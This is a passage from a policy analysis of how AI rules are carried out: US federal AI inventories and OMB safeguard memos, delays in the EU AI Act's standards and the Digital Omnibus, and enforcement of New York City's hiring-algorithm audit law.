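Because the status of 26 tasks is unknown, the true implementation rate could be anywhere from 27 per cent, if agencies had done none of them, to 84 per cent, if they had done them all. Lawrence and her colleagues could see only what agencies had made public, and a department may well have taken AI into account in its budget without announcing it.

At least one of the requirements that the Stanford researchers could not verify had probably not been met when they looked. Executive Order 13960 told the personnel agency to list the government's job-rotation programmes, so that agencies could use them to bring in people who understood AI. The agency later told GAO that it had created the list after asking for data in June 2023, which was more than two years after the order and several months after the Stanford search.

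Executive Order 13859 required agencies with power to regulate AI to post their plans by May 2021. Of the 41 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues thought the order covered, five had posted plans by November 2022. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 relevant laws and 10 obstacles to regulation in its plan. The Department of Energy was counted among the five although it had written "None" in every section.

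Some of the other 36 agencies may not have known that the order applied to them. The order covered agencies designated by a White House committee, but the committee never published a list, and a member did not supply one when the researchers asked. A year later, GAO recommended that the White House science office tell agencies whether they were covered. The office disagreed and had reported no progress by July 2024.

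### The inventory's path through the government

Compiling the inventory of AI uses involved several levels of the federal government. After the president signed the order in December 2020, a council of federal technology chiefs wrote instructions and a spreadsheet template and released them in autumn 2021. Departments had to collect entries from their sub-agencies and post the result. In each office, an employee had to decide which software counted as AI. The official definition included any artificial system "designed to approximate a cognitive task", but the order exempted AI inside common commercial products.

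By November 2022, eight months after the inventories were due, 168 of 220 agencies and sub-agencies did not appear in any inventory. Some may have had no AI to report, and the instructions did not make clear whether they had to say so. Lawrence and colleagues therefore checked 49 that an earlier survey had found using AI, and 23 of those were missing.

The published inventories also had gaps. The Department of Homeland Security left out the facial recognition system that its agency Customs and Border Protection uses on travellers, although the agency had a public website and six privacy assessments about it. All 45 Department of Energy entries came from three offices, each with one named contact, although a fourth office had advertised more than 60 AI projects. The researchers suspected that only those three offices had assigned someone to the job. In Lipsky's terms, the policy in each office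 depended in practice on what that person had time to do.

Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law in December 2022. A year later, GAO found that 20 large agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but that 15 of the 20 inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Ten agencies agreed with theirs, and only one rejected its recommendation outright. The Department of Homeland Security agreed and submitted its next inventory as proof that it had complied, but GAO found gaps in that one too.

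OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has since made the task clearer. Agencies that don't use AI must say so on their websites, and agencies unsure whether to report a use should include it. Agencies can report 20 routine uses, such as transcribing meetings, collectively, but may not withhold a use to avoid embarrassment. Defence and intelligence agencies remain exempt.

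Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) says that 56 agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. The Federal Reserve appears to be among them, since it now posts an *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), although the 2020 order exempted independent regulators like it. Government Executive calculates an increase of 105 per cent from 1,757 uses in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* calculates 69 per cent, from 2,133 uses, and attributes part of the increase to broader reporting. Neither figure therefore measures how fast the government's use of AI is growing. The entries also contain little detail, and Schneier complains in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that most descriptions are a single sentence.

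### AI officers and compliance plans

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained more than 100 requirements for agencies. OMB followed it in March 2024 with its overdue guidance, memo M-24-10. Each agency had to name a chief AI officer and publish either a plan for complying with the memo or a statement that it did not use AI.

Agencies obeyed this memo much better than the earlier orders. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that by October 2024, 86 per cent of large agencies had published a plan or statement, compared with 12 per cent for the plans under the 2019 order. The earlier figure also covers many small regulators, but the improvement holds for the 24 departments and agencies that a 1990 law on financial management singles out as the most important. Five of the 19 that the first study covered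 had published a plan, while all 24 did so in 2024, most on time.

Stanford HAI credits better leadership from the White House and the agencies. M-24-10 also made clear who had to act, and the new officers gave OMB a contact at each agency. Publicity may also have helped, since at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation after the first Stanford results came out in December 2022. These changes came together, at a time when ChatGPT had made AI much more prominent, so nobody can say how much each one contributed.

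Many agencies met the new requirements cheaply. Of the publicly named AI officers, 89 per cent already had another main job, such as running the agency's computer systems. Sixty-five per cent of agencies asked Congress for no specific AI money for 2025. The rest requested an average of $270,000 for the officer's work, excluding the Department of Defense, which requested $435 million. Of 42 compliance plans, 25 reported work on internal rules for generative AI, but only nine explained how the safeguards would work.

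### Safeguards for high-impact AI

After President Trump rescinded Biden's order, OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 with memo M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It kept the AI officers, the inventories and most of the rules about risk. AI is "high-impact" under the new memo if an agency uses its output as a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency that uses such AI must:

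- test it before use;
- assess its likely impact, with a review by somebody in the agency who did not help develop it;
- monitor it for harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- let people affected by a decision appeal to a human, when appropriate;
- take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document these safeguards. After that they had to stop using any high-impact AI that fell short.

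The new memo dropped M-24-10's requirements that agencies tell people when AI was involved and let them opt out (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026, *Between Niti and Nyaya*). The right to appeal survived, but it is hard to use if people don't know that AI played a part. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) adds that agencies no longer have to do as much to find and reduce discrimination in advance.

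The safeguards also have exceptions. They do not apply to intelligence agencies, national security systems, or small, short pilot projects that the AI officer certifies. The officer can also waive a safeguard if it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year. According to a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, the White House wants the same officers to be "change agents and AI advocates", so the person who decides on exceptions is also expected to promote AI.

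An agency can also decide that a use is not high-impact. The memo lists categories it presumes to be high-impact, but an official can rebut the presumption in writing. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an independent analysis of the government's data, counts 445 high-impact uses and another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then judged not to be. In August 2026 the federal personnel agency, OPM, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026).

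### The deadline of April 2026

When the deadline came, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table gives some of the results from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on safeguards for 90 high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
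| Labor | Reported one high-impact use, and said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring and independent review as unfinished |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for another |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses |
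| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update and did not reply |

The best evidence that the memo changed what an agency did comes from Veterans Affairs, which had by far the most work to do of the agencies that answered and took some systems out of use. However, its report consists of its own answers on a form, which cannot show whether its tests were adequate. Relabelling is also not always evasion. For example, one of the Department of Energy's two uses was Microsoft's Copilot office assistant, which is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

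Homeland Security's silence matters more because its agents use the Mobile Fortify app to identify people from photographs of their faces. FedScoop described the app as still in use, though the department may have put safeguards in place without reporting them. A partial government shutdown had restricted the department's work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, did not accept that as an excuse, since "people knew this deadline was coming up".

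The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses. It published its first AI inventory only in March 2026, although it had used machine learning against loan fraud since at least 2021, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. Agency officials told GAO that by March 2025 they had paused all AI still in use to check it against Trump's new orders. The agency also changed chief information officers several times early in Trump's second term.

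In September the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the inventory omitted a pilot project, a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir to help detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the project high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a loan as fraudulent. M-25-21 says AI can be high-impact even with human oversight, though the managers might be right if investigators examine every flag afresh. The project could have been exempt from the safeguards as a pilot, but pilots still belong in the inventory.

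The inspector general also found that the agency had not finished its AI strategy and that its AI governance board had never met. The agency accepted all six recommendations. Its deputy technology chief acknowledged that the agency had not met every requirement and wrote that it was "actively working" on the necessary structures.

### Money, staff, leadership and elections

Lawrence and her colleagues suggest that agencies may see the requirements as unfunded mandates, but a lack of money cannot be the main reason large agencies failed to publish plans in 2022, because they published similar plans in 2024 with hardly any new funding. Money and staff matter more for work that continues after publication, such as testing a system or checking its decisions. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Agriculture Department technology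 official called it "untenable" to keep a human involved in the department's use of AI after staff cuts. Human oversight is one of the seven safeguards, so for high-impact AI the department would have to find the staff, obtain a waiver or stop using the system.

Technical staff are also hard to recruit. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 per cent of new machine learning PhDs went into industry in 2020 and less than 2 per cent into government. In their 2024 plans, agencies often named a lack of resources and expertise as an obstacle. The hiring figures support the complaint about expertise, although agencies have an interest in blaming their budgets.

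The lack of a senior person in charge best explains the missing documents, because publication improved greatly once agencies had AI officers and the White House was paying attention. That lack also explains some recent failures. In 2026 GAO found four large agencies unprepared to share what they had learned from buying AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). None had a process for collecting those lessons, including the General Services Administration, which had built the website for sharing them.

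Changes of administration did limited damage to the requirements themselves. Trump issued the inventory order with six weeks left in office, after losing to Biden, but the requirement survived under Biden and is now law. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the Trump memo kept much of Biden's approach to risk, so agencies had effectively had two years to prepare. Changes of administration did more harm inside agencies like the Small Business Administration, where work stopped while new officials reviewed it.

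## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has a much longer delegation chain than the presidential orders on AI, which applied within a single government. The European Commission (the EU's executive), private standards organisations, 27 national governments and the companies that make and use AI must all act before the Act's strictest rules protect anyone. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a new law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, mainly because the standards and national authorities they relied on were not ready.

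### One duty for a hiring system

The Act bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are either parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems used for listed purposes, including policing, critical infrastructure and hiring. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the full text with the latest changes marked.

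A company that sells software to read job applications and rank the applicants is the provider of a high-risk system under the Act. For as long as the product is in use, the company must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the software against measures it chose in advance, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, if the software marks down people with career gaps, it may disadvantage women. The company has to discover this, reduce the effect and decide how much of it is tolerable.

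The Act does not define how much risk is tolerable or how to measure it. Harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply these details. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming it complies with the parts of the Act the standard covers. Companies may ignore the standards, but they must then show by their own methods that they comply.

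The table follows the risk management duty from the Commission to the employer.

| Step | Who must act | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request the standards | Commission | None | Requested in May 2023; new request in June 2025 |
| Write the risk management standard | CEN and CENELEC, two standards organisations | April 2025, then August 2025 | Missed both; still a draft |
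| Review the standard and cite it | Commission | None | Waiting for the standard |
| Name the enforcing authorities | 27 member states | 2 August 2025 | Some states acted late |
| Explain which systems are high-risk | Commission | 2 February 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| Manage risks and declare that the system conforms | Provider | 2 August 2026, now 2 December 2027 | Not yet due |
| Oversee the system and tell applicants about it | Employer | 2 August 2026, now 2 December 2027 | Not yet due |

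Each body with a deadline before the summer of 2026 missed it, at least in part. The provider and the employer are the last who have to act, and nobody can yet know whether they would have been on time.

### Writing the standard

The Commission asked for the standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. That was more than a year before the Act became law, so the experts began work while legislators were still changing the text. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives April 2025 as the first deadline. After CEN and CENELEC missed it, the Commission issued a new request in June with an August deadline, which they also missed.

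A joint committee of the two organisations writes the drafts. The European Commission described standard-setting as private, "market driven and consensus-based" in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as observers. They explain the law and warn about drafts that the Commission would later reject, but they have no vote and write none of the text. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard, which would make companies wait longer for one, but it cannot dictate the technical content.

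The national members of CEN and CENELEC normally comment on a draft standard in a stage called the Enquiry and later hold a formal vote on the final text. In October 2025, the two organisations decided that an AI standard that does well in the Enquiry can skip the vote, a change they called "exceptional and temporary" (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This saves months, but the committee will address members' comments only in the next version, so a standard may be published with a flaw that a member pointed out during the Enquiry.

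EN 18286, on quality management, was the first finished standard that companies could use to comply with the Act. It entered the Enquiry on 30 October 2025, seven weeks late, and its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, gave a publication date of January 2027. CEN and CENELEC adopted it about six months before that date, on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

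EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise its work, including governance, documentation and control over a product's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first parts of a larger set, with risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the subjects still to come. By October 2026, the hiring company could therefore follow a recognised standard for its quality system, but it still had none for deciding whether its ranking software was fair enough to sell.

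The draft of that standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026. Germany's standards body took public comments on it from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). EN 18286 became applicable 349 days after its Enquiry began. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be ready between mid-April 2027, counting from the date on the draft, and late August 2027, counting from the start of the German comment period. Providers would then have three to seven and a half months to apply it before December 2027. Under the original timetable, they could have had up to 15 months.

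Other drafts have been delayed longer. The cybersecurity standard was due to enter the Enquiry in August 2025 but did so in May 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks that it accurately reflects the law. The Commission's own staff do this check, and about a dozen officials practised it in February 2025 by reviewing all the drafts. For EN 18286, the three months between adoption and application suggest that this check is not the main cause of the delay.

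In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the development of AI standards and that the public could not see who employed the experts. The next month the Commission told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply of the European Commission (2026). Two days later, however, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness. Edelman found that American employers gradually shaped what courts accepted as compliance with civil rights law. If the complaint about dominance is right, AI companies are helping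 to define compliance with the AI Act before it reaches any court.

### National authorities and self-assessment

By 2 August 2025, a year before the high-risk duties were due, each member state had to name at least one authority to supervise AI on its market and another to approve outside assessors. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later cited "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as a reason for postponing those duties. It did not state how many of the 27 member states had been late or how many of the new authorities had the staff they needed.

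Naming an authority is much easier than staffing one. A parliament can meet the deadline by giving the job to an existing data protection office or market regulator. That body then needs staff who can tell from a company's test results whether its hiring software treats women fairly. The Act requires governments to give their authorities adequate resources, but each government sets its own budget and decides what is adequate.

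These authorities matter more for hiring software than for some other products. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. An independent body may have to do this for a medical device, but among the high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently require an outside assessor. A provider of hiring software assesses its own system, signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and enters it in an EU database. An outsider may never read its risk management file unless an authority asks for it, so a country without a working authority would be relying on the provider's own assessment.

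The provider may also conclude that its product is not high-risk, for instance because the software performs only a narrow clerical task. Software that ranks individual applicants should not qualify for this exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system, although legislators shortened the registration form in 2026. American agencies can similarly reclassify their own systems, and in both cases only someone who reads the reasons can tell an honest reclassification from an evasion.

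The employer, last in the chain, has to use the software as the instructions direct, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. An employer can do little of this well if the provider's instructions are poor, so errors made earlier in the chain reach the applicant through the employer.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

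In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support that companies needed. Duties for listed uses such as hiring would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that this support was available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products would have begun 12 months after confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028.

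Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the link to readiness and kept only the final dates. This gave companies certainty, but it also meant the rules could no longer take effect sooner if standards were ready early.

| Rule | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
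| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-made content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

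The Omnibus took effect barely in time. If it had been delayed by another week, the high-risk duties would have begun without standards. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed about the rules for regulated products. The Council promised its approval in a letter of 13 May, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July.

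For eight months, then, companies had to prepare for two different dates. EU banks welcomed the delay for high-risk systems but still had to tell customers, from August, when they were dealing with a chatbot (Clancy, June 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

### Missing tools or political pressure

Legislators explained in the regulation that delays in publishing standards and guidance and in setting up authorities had made compliance more expensive than expected and threatened the effective start of the rules. Parliament said in its press release that postponing the rules was meant to prevent legal uncertainty. The missed deadlines support this account. By November 2025, CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines, the quality management draft had only just gone out for comment, and the cybersecurity draft was still six months from that stage, so nobody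 could reasonably have expected a full set of standards by the following August.

Critics saw the proposed pause as a retreat under pressure. In July 2025, leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The Commission refused, then proposed a pause four months later. American officials had also been attacking European technology rules since at least February, when Vice President Vance did so in Paris. More than a hundred civil society groups condemned the wider Digital Omnibus package, which also covered data protection, as a rollback of digital rights.

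The order of events fits both explanations. The second deadline for the standards passed between the Commission's refusal and its proposal, which gave it a new reason to change its mind. But the standards were already two months late when it refused, and lobbying continued throughout. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the changes reflect a growing debate about how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection, a view that also fits either explanation.

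Missing standards were reason enough to postpone the duties that depend on them. They do not explain why legislators also weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which had applied since February 2025 and needed no standard. Legislators justified that change in the regulation by citing the burden on companies, especially small ones. Concern about competitiveness probably explains much of the loosening that came with the delay. But legislators also added a ban on "nudifying" tools and gave the Commission more power over large platforms, which suggests that they were not simply giving way to industry.

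Some critics think the Omnibus did too little for companies. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). In this view, the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time. A defender of the Act could agree but argue that the Commission should use that time to finish the standards and leave the duties unchanged.

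### The shorter chain for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Their developers deal with the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and no national authority or standards organisation has to act first. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), this power made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that national authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act on the same day.

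Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that shows developers how to meet these duties. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, but it appeared on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began. By August 2025 its signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

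Meta still has to obey the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. No comparable legal duties backed the Seoul pledge, and companies that published no framework after Seoul faced only criticism.

The Code gives developers who follow it less legal certainty than a standard would. Parliament's research service points out that only harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The Commission thus replaced standard-setting, the slowest part of the process, with a document it could get sooner.

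Much of the Code also needs interpretation. One commitment requires developers of the most powerful models to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the management works. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI employees who warned of security problems before the Hugging Face hack seem to have lacked such support. On 28 October 2026, more than a year after companies had signed, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal analysis of the commitment and a detailed checklist. Like the late guidance for American agencies, it came after the work should have started.

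That report is one of the few visible results of the first months of enforcement, and outsiders have limited means of judging the rest. For the AI systems it supervises, for instance, the AI Office must publish any decision that a company has broken the rules and any commitment the Office has made binding, but it need not publish its earlier requests for information. When it publishes nothing, it could be investigating carefully or not at all.

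The Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If the maker of a large model sold hiring software based on it, the AI Office would normally supervise that software in place of 27 national authorities. The office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines, as well as daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover. When a national authority asks it to act, it has four months to say whether it will.

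The Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but that figure includes people who fund research and promote the use of AI. Five of the seven officials who observe the standards committee come from the unit that also supervises the Act's implementation. In the introductory recitals of the 2026 regulation, legislators wrote that the Commission "should allocate adequate human, financial and technical resources" to the office, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. Recitals impose no duty by themselves. The office therefore has binding new tasks without a binding commitment to fund them, which is close to an unfunded mandate.

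### What the delay costs

Applying the rules on time without standards would also have caused problems. A small provider of hiring software would have had to invent a method for judging fairness, or pay a consultant to invent one, and authorities in different countries could then have reached different verdicts on it. Large companies could have afforded lawyers, but many others would probably have produced whatever documents looked safest and begun to comply only on paper. On these grounds, postponing the rules was sensible.

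But the repair changed the date more than the process that had missed the earlier one. Legislators again used a recital to tell the Commission to have support ready "in due time", and they set no date for the standards. The Act already allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are late, but these specifications were late too. A stronger repair would have required the Commission to start writing specifications on a set day in early 2027 for any subject that still lacked a standard. As things stand, a delay of a few months to the risk management standard would recreate the situation of 2026.

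The delay leaves job applicants, among others, with less protection. A hiring tool that screens 10,000 people a month will screen 160,000 in the 16 months between the old date and the new one. Discrimination and data protection law still cover them, but an applicant usually has to suspect unfair treatment before using either. The risk management duty would have required the provider to look for unfair treatment before an applicant suspected it.

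For some products the delay may be permanent. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The 2026 regulation clarifies that the exemption covers every further copy of the same model. A provider that launches hiring software in October 2027 can therefore keep selling the unchanged product to private employers in 2028 and 2029 without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original date, it would have had to meet them from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Software changes often, so many products will lose the exemption, but providers now have a reason to put off major improvements, even those that would make their systems fairer.

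The delay also penalised companies that had prepared for the first deadline. They had paid for lawyers, tests and documents in time for August 2026, while competitors that had done nothing got another 16 months. Companies deciding in 2027 when to start preparing for the new December deadline will remember that those that waited spent less.

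## New York City's hiring-algorithm law and Colorado's AI Act

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers to have certain hiring tools checked for bias. The European Union's rules for such software are due to apply more than four years later. Few employers in the city have published the results of their checks, and the city has done little to make them do so. Colorado passed a much broader AI law in 2024, then postponed it and replaced it before it took effect.

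### What New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may not use one unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website before using the tool. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

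The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. In an example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool advances 215 of 412 white men and 95 of 226 Black men to the next stage. White men have the highest rate of any group, so the impact ratio for Black men is

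$$\frac{95/226}{215/412} = \frac{0.420}{0.522} \approx 0.81$$

Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a practice disadvantages a group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) stress in *Auditing the Audits* that this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. It is especially unreliable for small groups. In the city's example, the tool advances 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Advancing one more woman would raise it to 0.90. The rules would also let the auditor omit this ratio, because the group makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but the employer would still have to publish the group's size and selection rate.

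Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply with the law, though it might face a lawsuit under other laws against discrimination.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick and colleagues object that such measures do not reflect how employers use the tools. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and all ten are men, the published audit will not show the disparity.

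### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The department's final rule limits that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The first draft also covered using the output to "modify" those conclusions, but the department dropped that word. At a hearing in January 2023, seven of ten speakers complained that the department's reading was too narrow, according to HR Brew's *NYC’s bill to regulate automated hiring software faces challenges* (2023).

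The table shows how three employers could use the same software on the same applicants with different legal results.

| Employer | Weight of software score | Weight of interview | Weight of experience | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35% | 25% | Yes |
| B | 30% | 35% | 35% | No, unless the score can overrule the rest |
| C | One third | One third | One third | No, unless the score can overrule the rest |

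Each employer judges how much weight its tool carries in hiring decisions and need not report its conclusion to the city. Even an honest employer may find this hard to judge, since a recruiter who reads a ranked list may not know how much the ranking influenced the choice. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* cites the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who says companies treat any human involvement as an exemption. Human involvement alone does not exempt an employer under the rule, and employer A is covered even though a person conducts the interviews. But an outsider could not prove that employer A is covered without knowing the weights.

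### The search for audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed, which turned up two more audits.

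They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The list included employers already known to have published audits, which would tend to raise the count.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call a case "null compliance" when an outsider can confirm neither compliance nor a violation. They give seven possible reasons for finding nothing, only some of which would be violations under the law's wording.

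| Possible reason | Violation? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No |
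| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Depends on whether the place was "clear and conspicuous" |

Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. All 23 may have been right, but nobody outside those companies could check their claims.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The 13 different audit reports in the study contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in the city had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though it may have stopped using the tool. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of violations could cost an employer at most $547,500, while a discrimination case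 could cost much more, so a lawyer might advise a company to risk the city's fine.

Published ratios can also understate disparities because applicants often leave out their race or sex. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.84. If it also rejected 20 women who did not state their sex, the true ratio would be 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues, who collected 116 audits published by November 2024, found that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, so anyone measuring change over time has to save copies.

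The law has still had some effect. It created a market for auditors and made figures about some hiring tools public for the first time. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this made its hiring fairer, because the law does not require anyone to measure the bias of the human recruiters who take over.

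### The Comptroller checks the department

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces New York City's law mainly by responding to complaints. The State Comptroller, New York State's chief auditor, reviewed this enforcement over the two years to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

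The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, on matters such as the bias auditor's independence, the data used and how employers had published results. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department had taken the 32 names from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore missed every employer that had published nothing, including any that had ignored the law altogether.

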